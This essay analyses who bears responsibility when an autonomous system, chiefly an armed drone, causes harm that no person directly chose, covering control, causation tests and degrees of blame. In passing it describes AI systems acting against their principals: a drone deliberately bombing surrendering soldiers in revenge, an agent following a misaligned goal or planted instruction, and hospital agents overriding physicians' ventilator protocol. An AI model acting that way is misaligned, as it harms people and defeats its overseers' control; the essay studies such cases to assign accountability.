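# Causation without command: responsibility when an AI component decides the outcome and no person controls it

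## What is the problem when a machine decides and no person is in command?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the attack. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. During the patrol, the radio link fails. The drone comes upon a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender, classifies them as a legitimate target, and bombs them. Neither the commander nor the engineers who built the drone picked out these soldiers, and with the link down, the commander could not call off the attack. We will call this the one-operator case.

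A pilot who had bombed the column on the same mistaken belief would have had to answer for it. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is responsible when a machine makes the choice instead, and the argument now extends beyond weapons. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), describes the question of who is responsible for them as a central unresolved challenge for deploying them among people.

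### Responsibility, control and command

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and in the one-operator case one can hold without another. Causal responsibility means having caused an outcome, whether or not blame is due. A faulty brake can be causally responsible for a crash, as the drone can be for the deaths. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes it fitting for others to demand an answer from them, or to blame or praise them. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's part in an outcome, and it can hold without blame. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies in a properly performed operation still owes the family an account. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field, points out that finding someone who owes an explanation need not mean finding someone to blame. A commander might therefore have to explain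 the launch while it remains undecided whether anyone is to blame.

Legal liability is what a court can impose, and a legislature can attach it to people who did nothing morally wrong. An AI system cannot at present be legally responsible for its own actions because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

Most of the dispute is about control, the power to settle whether an outcome occurs. Accounts differ considerably on what that power requires. Command is control exercised by giving orders to an agent who carries them out. The drone carried out the order "engage legitimate targets", but it acted on a false classification. People disagree about whether the commander thereby had command over this bombing or only over the launch.

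Much of the literature treats a machine like the drone as a minimal agent, something that decides and acts but cannot itself be morally responsible. "Decides" here means only what it means when we say that a driverless car decides to brake.

Some of the tools for analyzing such cases come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome depends on the choices of several parties. A party that chooses among actions is a player. A strategy is a plan that says what a player does in every situation it may face, including situations that never arise. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines a strategy as a function that picks a next step at each decision point under the player's control. A coalition is a set of players treated as acting together. These definitions don't require a player to be human or to have a conscience, so a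 machine can be a player.

### How the people drop out

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins its argument with ordinary machines. Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With most machines, the maker transfers control to the user by supplying a manual that states what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a person who uses a candle properly is responsible if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

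Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because no one can specify in a manual what they will do. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own parameters after installation. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, because the system learns by trial and error and could not do so without making errors.

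Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect all of it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. With reinforcement learning, the machine keeps changing in use, and the tests go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, and an autonomous agent acts where its maker may not see it. Over these stages the programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He thinks it is unrealistic to do without such machines, so morality and law have to deal with the gap.

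The argument applies in full to a drone that goes on adjusting its target recognition in the field. It applies less fully if the engineers froze the software before take-off and measured how often it errs, because the drone is still opaque but its error rate is known. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their optimum, this guarantees nothing about a particular elevator and so does not help to say who is responsible. That seems to dismiss error rates too quickly. An error rate does not settle who is at fault, but a commander can use it to judge what risk the order carries, and people answer for risks they knowingly take. Matthias partly grants the point by allowing that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but then sets this aside as a separate matter.

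*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the same reasoning to today's AI agents. Neither the user nor the developer can foresee what an agent will do with a prompt. The user wrote the prompt, but a misaligned goal, an instruction planted by a third party or an error may lead the agent to do something the user did not ask for.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar impasse in the ethics of war. In Sparrow's example, a drone deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps in revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He reasons that this is the least respect owed to an enemy, that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that nobody can prosecute a war crime if no one is responsible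 for it. He accepts that there may be no one to blame for individual accidents, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result.

He then considers who might be responsible, starting with the designers. They are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway accept the risk. And a weapon that learns from experience will make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming the designers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

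Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer for what it does, until "at some point" it is not fair at all. He agrees that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for the shells that land off target, and that the same holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

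Sparrow argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if it is a fit object of punishment or reward, and that punishment requires an ability to suffer that would move people to sympathy, or to remorse if the machine proved innocent. He doubts that machines will ever have this ability. A machine that did would be a moral person whose destruction mattered as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk. Sparrow compares weapons below that threshold to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer who is blamed for decisions outside the officer's control.

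Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects the practice to erode because battles are getting faster and an enemy will attack the communication links first.

The argument depends mostly on the step about the commander, and the one-operator case casts doubt on that step. A drone that mistakes one kind of column for another seems much more like a stray shell than a drone that kills prisoners out of revenge does. Sparrow could reply that the drone still selected the column, which no shell does. But he doesn't say how much autonomy is too much, and he explicitly sets aside the nature of free will. An argument by elimination also needs a complete list of candidates, and his leaves out the ministry that bought the weapon and the armed force as an organisation.

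### When a harm without a culprit is a gap

A responsibility gap has to be more than a harm for which nobody is responsible, since many such harms don't seem unjust to anyone. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss.

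The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offered a definition in 2019, which Da Silva thinks may be the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A responsibility gap occurs if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. if a human person had done it, that person would be responsible.

A flood is not a responsibility gap, even if it kills as many people as a bomb, because it has no beliefs and makes no decisions. Without the requirement of a minimal agent, the other two conditions would count a flood as a gap, since someone who deliberately flooded a valley would certainly be responsible.

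The drone meets conditions 1 and 3, at least if a pilot in its place would have been at fault. The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow are meant to establish condition 2, but Himmelreich rejects their reasoning about the commander, who in his view controls the risk even without controlling the particular strike. The definition is also too broad. A wolf that kills a hiker meets all three conditions, but few people see a moral deficit there. The difference is presumably that people built the drone and sent it out, which the definition does not mention.

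Da Silva instead defines a gap by amount, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people firmly judge that someone should bear and how much the leading theories allow anyone to assign. If everyone took reasonable precautions against a storm, it would be unreasonable to expect a culprit for the damage, so there is no mismatch. This definition includes a case that Himmelreich's all-or-nothing condition excludes, in which the commander bears some responsibility for a careless launch but less than the deaths seem to warrant.

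### Two senses of the gap, and a second case

Separate lines of research use the phrase "responsibility gap" for two different problems, which Naumov and Tao (2025) distinguish in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. In the first, which worries Matthias and Sparrow, the party that would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as children, animals and many AI systems do. In the second, a procedure for making joint decisions leaves no single agent responsible for the outcome, even though every participant may be a competent adult.

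Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give an example of a gap in procedure. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Both dump their waste at the same time. Neither factory could have saved the fish by holding back, because the other's waste would have killed them anyway. Jiang and Naumov count a party as responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did, and by that test neither factory is responsible.

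Mohsen and Naumov imagine a company that lets a single AI agent decide where each of six factories dumps its waste. Because the agent can always spread the waste so that no fish die, by their definition it is responsible whenever fish die, and the procedure leaves no responsibility gap. This will do little to reassure anyone who shares Sparrow's doubts about blaming machines.

Some philosophers would treat the two problems as one. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap created by AI reduces either to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible, or to the question of whether a collective can itself be responsible. This is plausible for large systems with many makers and users. It fits the one-operator case less well, because that case involves many hands only if we look beyond the commander to everyone who designed,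 tested and bought the drone.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes a hospital where a group of AI agents reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol and a patient dies. The physician did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it.

Take the drone from the one-operator case and give two operators the power to launch it. Either launch is enough to send it on patrol, and a second launch order changes nothing. The operators choose at the same moment, neither knowing what the other will do, and both launch. Once the drone is in the air nobody can recall it. On any patrol there is a 2% chance that it wrongly strikes surrendering soldiers, whoever launched it, and on this patrol it does. This is the two-launcher case, and its structure fits on one line:

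Harm = (launch 1 or launch 2) and strike

Here "strike" means that the drone wrongly attacks once it is on patrol. In the one-operator case, the commander could at least have left the drone on the ground. The two operators here could have stopped the harm as a coalition, but neither could have done so alone, because if one had held back, the other's order would have launched the same drone.

Naumov and Tao describe the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles, in which two officers had to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. Either officer could therefore prevent a launch by doing nothing. If either key alone were enough, neither officer could prevent a launch this way.

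That leaves the drone, which a modeller can treat in two ways. If its error is a chance move, an event determined by fixed probabilities rather than a player's choice, then nobody in the model could have prevented the deaths alone. If the drone is a third player, it could have prevented them by not firing. The procedure then has a responsible party, but it is a minimal agent that nobody can sensibly blame.

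## Does the person who deploys a machine control what it decides?

Matthias and Sparrow excuse the commander because the commander had no control over the drone's choice of target. In the 2019 reply that the one-operator case comes from, Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and, for the sake of argument, that a responsibility gap would be a moral problem. But he thinks the commander did control the risk that the drone would attack the wrong people, and that this is enough control. If Himmelreich is right, the commander can at least be answerable for taking the risk.

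### Control over a risk

Himmelreich calls the relevant kind of control "robust tracking control". A person has it over an outcome if

1. there is an order the person can give,
2. if the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if the person did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

An order here is any instruction the machine can process. The requirement to look at all similar situations rules out luck. Suppose a gunner fires blind over a hill and happens to hit a tank. The tank would have survived if the gunner had held fire, but it would also have survived if the wind had been slightly different, so the gunner did not control its destruction. Raising the chance of an outcome that might well have occurred anyway is not enough for control either. Himmelreich leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar.

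He first applies the test to a simple case, Command 1. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in every similar situation where the commander gave the order, and in none where the commander didn't. The commander therefore controls the bombing, even though a machine carries it out.

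In Command 2, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and does not stay in contact with it. The weapon comes across a target that it must attack at once or not at all. It attacks, and the target turns out to be legitimate. The commander does not control the bombing of this target, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to bomb a different target, or nothing. But the commander does control something less specific. Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes:

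- the particular outcome, that the weapon goes on patrol and bombs this target
- the probabilistic outcome, that the weapon goes on patrol and bombs some target or none

The commander controls the probabilistic outcome, because it occurs whenever the commander gives the order and never otherwise. The only added fact in the one-operator case is that the drone bombs people it should have spared. The commander controlled whether there was a patrol on which the drone might bomb these soldiers, but not whether it bombed them.

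### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for these deaths, and not just for a patrol on which deaths might occur. Himmelreich points out that the following claims are inconsistent:

1. The commander does not control the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Giving up any one of these claims removes the inconsistency and avoids the argument for a gap. Someone with a less demanding notion of control can give up claim 1. People who believe in moral luck give up claim 2 because they think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Other philosophers give it up because they hold people responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes. Tracing theorists also reject it, because they think a person can be responsible for something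 outside their control if it goes back to an earlier choice that they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have decided not to drink. In the bombing case, the earlier choice would be the decision to launch.

Himmelreich gives up claim 3. He agrees that the commander is responsible, but he thinks our intuitions are little evidence of what exactly the commander is responsible for. In a case he calls Random Killing, a killer has two victims in his power and switches on a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer did not control which victim died, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich concludes that control over a probabilistic outcome, here that one victim or the other dies, can be enough for responsibility.

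But unlike the killer, who meant to kill, the commander did not mean to kill prisoners. Himmelreich answers this objection with a case called Failed Rescue, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is risky. It fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team did not want anyone to die, but still has to answer for the decision and may owe an apology to those it harmed. Blame would be appropriate only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

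By the same reasoning, Himmelreich thinks the commander has the same control whether the drone misidentifies its victims or, as in Sparrow's example, means to kill prisoners. Either way, the commander took the risk by launching it. He adds that commanders can foresee the risk, because armed forces test such weapons before using them and tell commanders how often they fail. This seems right for the kinds of error that tests measure, but less convincing for a drone that behaves well in tests and forms bad intentions later.

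Himmelreich's rejection of claim 3 is also less firm than it looks. He allows that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" may be true, as long as it is grounded in the killer's control over the probabilistic outcome. But then the matching sentence about the commander may be true as well, and claim 3 can stand. He would have to reject the strict version of claim 2 instead, which says that people must control the very thing they are responsible for. That would put him close to the tracing theorists.

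Whether a commander is responsible for a death or only for risking it matters to the families of the dead. Suppose 50 commanders each send out an identical drone with a 2% chance of a wrongful strike, and one of the drones kills surrendering soldiers. All 50 took the same risk. If they are responsible only for taking it, the commander whose drone killed the soldiers is responsible for no more than the other 49. Himmelreich could reply that only this commander has anyone to apologise to. But then what a commander owes depends partly on luck, as believers in moral luck hold.

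### How much is there to control?

Written out in full, the probabilistic outcome is

drone on patrol and (it bombs some target or it bombs none)

The part in brackets is always true, so the whole is true exactly when the drone is on patrol. Controlling this outcome therefore just means controlling deployment, and neither Matthias nor Sparrow denied that the commander does that. The description also leaves out how dangerous the drone is, since the commander controls the same outcome whether the drone errs on 2% of patrols or 20%. The outcome in Random Killing, that one of two people dies, is far from trivial, and the killer makes it certain, whereas the commander makes a wrongful death possible.

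Treating the chance of a wrongful strike as the outcome can repair the argument. The commander controls that chance, because it is 2% if he launches the drone and zero if he doesn't. A person might clearly have to justify a 2% chance of killing surrendering soldiers. But the repair works only if the error rate is much the same in all relevantly similar situations. If 2% is an average over quiet regions and regions where soldiers surrender every day, or if the drone keeps learning in use, the commander controls whether there is a risk but not how large it is.

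Himmelreich's definition sets no limit on how improbable a harm can be and still belong to the outcome the commander controls. It includes even a one-in-a-billion accident, such as a panel falling off the drone and killing a farmer, because that might happen on patrol. A threshold, such as ignoring any harm with a chance below 5%, would exclude such accidents, but it would also exclude risks that are small for each commander and add up across many. If each of 200 patrols has an independent 2% chance of a wrongful strike, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, yet a 5% threshold would leave none of the 200 commanders responsible.

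The official who approved the patrols, however, came close to having robust tracking control over the harm itself, because the approval made a wrongful strike almost certain and there would have been none without it. The person with the most control may therefore be well above the commander in the hierarchy.

### When two people can launch

Himmelreich assumes that commanders at the same level have domains of control that do not overlap. In a footnote he also sets aside overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough by itself. The two-launcher case violates the assumption and is a case of overdetermination. The chance of a wrongful strike depends on the operators' choices as follows:

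| | Operator 2 launches | Operator 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator 1 launches** | 2% | 2% |
| **Operator 1 holds back** | 2% | 0% |

Operator 1 meets the second condition for robust tracking control, because launching puts the drone in the air whatever operator 2 does. But operator 1 fails the third condition, because operator 2 also launched and the drone would have flown with the same 2% risk even if operator 1 had not. The same is true of operator 2, so neither operator controls even the risk. The pair does control it, provided we count the pair as giving the order when either of them launches.

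Himmelreich offers his conditions as sufficient for control, not as necessary, so failing to meet them does not prove that the operators lacked control. But he treats them as necessary when he says that the commander in Command 2 does not control the particular bombing, and relaxing them here would be arbitrary.

The result is hard to accept, because it means that an armed force could free an operator of responsibility for a risk by giving someone else a launch button too. Judging operators by what they believed would avoid this result in some cases, but it would depart from Himmelreich's account, which is about what would have happened. Suppose operator 1 thought there was a 50% chance that operator 2 would launch. From operator 1's point of view, launching raised the risk of a wrongful strike from 1% to 2%, and it is reasonable to hold operator 1 responsible for that increase. But this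 approach would still excuse an operator who was sure that the other would launch.

### Guidance control and meaningful human control

Other philosophers argue that a person can have control without the power to prevent anything. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) examined responsibility for the consequences of actions, and their 1998 book argued that responsibility requires only what they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it responds well enough to reasons and is the person's own. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of an agoraphobic who fails the first condition because he sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street but cannot do it. Brainwashing violates the second condition. People make a process their own only if they see that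 their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those decisions. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition and cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

*Responsibility Control Omissions* defends the view that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, and sometimes for a consequence they could not have prevented. Suppose a voter chooses a candidate for her own reasons, unaware that a device in her brain would have made her choose the same candidate if she had wavered. She still seems responsible for her vote. Similarly, in the two-launcher case, each operator decided to launch for their own reasons, so the other's readiness to launch need not excuse them. The parallel is not exact, because both operators' orders go through, while the voter's device stays idle. *Omissions, Responsibility,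 and Symmetry* describes examples like the voter's as preemptive overdetermination, in which the backup never has to act.

In the one-operator case, the commander has guidance control over the launch. Himmelreich thinks that on this view the commander also controls the particular bombing. This second claim is not obvious, because the process that picked out the soldiers took place in the drone. Its truth depends on whether the drone's processing can count as part of the commander's own decision-making.

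Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it can. Their subject is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. The principle won wide support among governments and scholars before anyone had a detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions:

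- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly react to them because of its effects.

Himmelreich's version of tracking requires an outcome to follow an order, while theirs requires a machine to follow reasons. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using the snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that recognised surrender only by a white flag would fail to recognise the surrender of soldiers who had only laid down their arms.

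Whether the drone in the one-operator case meets the tracking condition depends on why it erred. The condition requires only reasonable reliability, so a drone that nearly always recognises surrender may still meet it after one mistake. A drone that cannot recognise surrender at all does not track the reasons of a commander who wants to spare prisoners, though it may track those of a commander who doesn't care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war does have meaningful control, because the weapon responds to that commander's bad reasons. They accept this because they don't think control guarantees good conduct. But it makes their account a poor guide to blame, since a well-meaning commander who sends out an unsuitable weapon might be reckless precisely because the weapon is not under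 control.

They also doubt that commanders currently meet the tracing condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can obey the law on that battlefield, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may be unable to weigh all this even if official procedures require it. Control also fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that only commanders are responsible for its use, unless someone else both knows those limits and feels responsible.

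In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders do this thinking in advance, as patients can when they write directives for a time when they will be unable to decide about their own care. Commanders would get to know a weapon in simulations and exercises, then authorise its future actions in an "advance control directive" for which they remain accountable. In the one-operator case, such a directive might have barred the drone from attacking large groups of soldiers after losing its radio link.

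Overdetermination is not a problem for the tracking and tracing conditions, because neither depends on the power to prevent harm. Both operators in the two-launcher case can meet the tracing condition if they have the right training, but so can an engineer who was asleep at the time. We can use the conditions to determine whether a system is under human control, but they largely leave open who controls it.

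### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the debate about responsibility gaps rests on a confusion. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine or organisation does something for which blame is fitting, but there is no human to blame. They argue that such a case is impossible. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. So either someone is to blame, perhaps for an earlier failure, or blame was never fitting.

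Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which depends on whether a human being in the machine's place would have been responsible. They say a young child would be a better comparison, because children are not full moral agents either, and it does not trouble us that they escape blame. We do find it very troubling, though, when an adult gives a child a loaded gun. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably agree, because they want to shift attention to the people who equip the machine.

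They propose to look for control gaps instead. A machine has a control gap when the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In practice, a control gap means the machine exposes others to an unacceptable risk. People can have control gaps too, as a drunk driver does even if nobody gets hurt.

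Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the people who make a machine's actions possible its enablers. These include designers, manufacturers and regulators, who have a duty to close control gaps. They can do this by building a machine that better imitates moral control, giving people the means to intervene, adding safety barriers, or restricting where the machine operates. If they neglect this duty and someone is harmed as a result, they are indirectly to blame.

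In the one-operator case, the verdict depends on whether a 2% risk of killing surrendering soldiers is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the drone had a control gap on every patrol, including the 98% that ended without a wrongful strike. If the risk is acceptable, the deaths were a blameless accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not say where the limit lies, though they think it may be stricter for machines than for people. They do not list commanders among the enablers, but a commander who decides where and when to send the drone affects the risk and should probably count as one.

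In the two-launcher case, the drone is equally dangerous whether one operator launches it or both do, so overdetermination does not affect the verdict on the drone. The theory is less informative about the two operators. But it also applies to organisations, and a procedure that lets either operator launch an irrecoverable weapon without the other's consent looks like a control gap in the organisation.

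### Is pressing the button enough?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that the commander had control simply by deciding whether to switch the weapon on. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a start button. When a part is missing, the robots change the car's design to do without it. Nobody told them to do this, but Calderonio denies that they decided anything, because they were executing a program that a person had started. Unlike a person woken by an alarm clock, who can choose to stay in bed, the factory cannot refuse to start.

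Similarly, Calderonio thinks activating a weapon is the last relevant act of will before the harm, and that without it nothing would have happened. A commander can also foresee that an autonomous weapon may make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that whoever presses the button takes full responsibility for what the system does.

Calderonio's claim goes much further than Himmelreich's, on a weaker basis. Himmelreich's conditions for control include that the order would reliably bring about the outcome (the second) and that nothing would have happened without it (the third). Calderonio keeps the third condition but drops the second. The engineers' work and the ministry's purchase were also necessary for the strike. Calderonio picks out the commander's decision because it came last, but does not explain why whoever decides last should bear all the responsibility.

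He also admits that, in his own example of the robots redesigning the car, it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. He is unsure about harms that appear months or years after someone starts a system. He leans towards thinking that the person remains responsible, but finds that this kind of responsibility fits poorly with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

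The two-launcher case is a more direct problem for Calderonio, because either press alone would still have made something happen.

Gong (2025) also focuses on the people who started the events, but argues that responsibility should go primarily to those who deliberately used their control to make the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit personally from doing so. The commander in the one-operator case launched the drone deliberately but may have gained nothing personally, so a contractor who profited from selling it might be a better candidate. With two operators, the proposal works only if each one's order helped cause the loss of control even though the other's was sufficient.

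## When is the machine's decision the cause of the harm?

In the two-launcher case, the drone would have flown even if one of the operators had not launched it, but the soldiers would have lived without its mistaken attack. If a cause must be something without which the harm would not have happened, the machine's attack caused the deaths and neither operator's launch did. Other tests of causation count the launches as causes too.

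### Writing the case as an equation

Researchers often state these tests using structural equations, which specify how the value of each variable depends on the values of others. The two-launcher case needs only one, which the first section gave in words:

H = (L1 or L2) and S

L1 and L2 stand for the launches, S for the strike and H for the harm. Each variable is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and in the actual case all four are 1. To find out what would have happened if operator 1 had not launched, we set L1 to 0, leave L2 and S alone, and recalculate H, which is still 1.

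In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes endogenous variables, whose values the model determines, from exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it. Only endogenous variables can be causes. A modeller who treats the drone's error as exogenous therefore rules out the machine's decision as a cause before applying any test. Giving the strike its own endogenous variable, S, avoids this, but the model still does not represent the strike as a decision. The equation for S leaves out agency and knowledge, so it would be the same if S stood for a jammed bomb release.

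### Three tests

The tests classify the strike and the launches as follows:

| Test | Strike | Launch 1 | Launch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |

Under the but-for test, which is standard in law, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. A factor that passes is a difference-maker. The strike passes because setting S to 0 makes H 0. Neither launch passes, because the other launch would still have put the drone in the air. In the one-operator case, the commander's launch also passes, because nobody else could have sent the drone.

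The but-for test gives the wrong answer in some very simple cases. In a well-known example that Halpern repeats, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) formalizes the test and defines a set of facts as sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Launch 1 and the strike together guarantee the deaths, even if operator 2 holds back. The strike without launch 1 does not guarantee them, because both operators might have held back. Launch 1 is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set.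 The same reasoning applies to launch 2 and to the strike, since a launch alone does not guarantee the deaths.

In 2001, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that allows us to imagine changes elsewhere in the model before applying the but-for test. If operator 2 had held back, launch 1 would have made the difference, so it counts as a cause. But this definition can produce false causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. If someone had poisoned it, the antidote would have saved the drinker, so under the 2001 definition the antidote caused the drinker to survive.

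Halpern's modified definition allows us to hold other variables fixed at their actual values, but not to change them. Something is a cause of an outcome if

1. both it and the outcome happened,
2. changing it would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and
3. no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The strike meets all three. Launch 1 fails condition 2, since operator 2's launch keeps the drone in the air whichever variables we hold fixed. But changing both launches, and not just one, would have prevented the deaths. The two launches are therefore jointly a cause, and each is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this definition, so being only part of a cause does little to excuse either operator. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove,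 Alechina and Dastani, 2025) proves that a group's choices cause an outcome, in Halpern's sense, only if the group had a strategy to avoid that outcome while everyone else acted as the model prescribes.

The verdict on the launches can change when we add detail to the model. Suppose the launch software reads operator 1's order first and looks at operator 2's only if operator 1 has not given one. We can add a variable B for "the drone flies on operator 2's order":

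B = (not L1) and L2

H = (L1 or B) and S

On this patrol B is 0, because operator 1 gave an order. If we hold B at 0 and set L1 to 0, the drone stays on the ground. Operator 1's launch is now a cause by itself, and operator 2's is not even part of a cause. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire with two possible sources, and counts it as a strength of the definition that the verdict depends on how the outcome came about. That seems right for Suzy's rock, but it is harder to believe that operator 2 is morally better off than operator 1 because of a line of code neither of them has seen.

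### Degrees of responsibility

These tests treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a factor came to being decisive. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. They use the 2001 definition of causation, so each launch counts as a cause.

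The deaths already depend on the strike, so k is 0 and the strike has degree 1. They would depend on launch 1 if we changed launch 2, so k is 1 and launch 1 has degree 1/2. Launch 2 also has degree 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1 because they are not shares of a fixed total. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each of the 11 voters has degree 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. If the drone needed both operators' orders to take off, the strike and both launches would each have degree 1, for a total of 3.

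If ten operators could each launch the drone alone, and all did, each launch would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and the strike would still have degree 1. Extra launch buttons lower each operator's degree, much as they removed each operator's control on Himmelreich's account. Chockler and Halpern point out that American law often does not reduce responsibility in this way. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

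They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and say that moral responsibility also requires looking at intentions and alternative actions. The drone's degree of 1 is therefore no reason to blame it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) separately criticizes the degree because it depends only on the smallest group in which a party matters, whereas a Shapley value accounts for every such group.

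Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their action to have, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

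Suppose operator 1 knew about the 2% risk and thought there was a 50% chance that operator 2 would launch. If the drone struck wrongly, operator 1's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if operator 2 had launched and 1 otherwise. Operator 1's degree of blame is

0.02 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.015

An operator who was certain that the other operator would launch has a degree of blame of 0.01. The same operator had no blame under the comparison of risk with and without the launch. The commander in the one-operator case has a degree of blame of 0.02.

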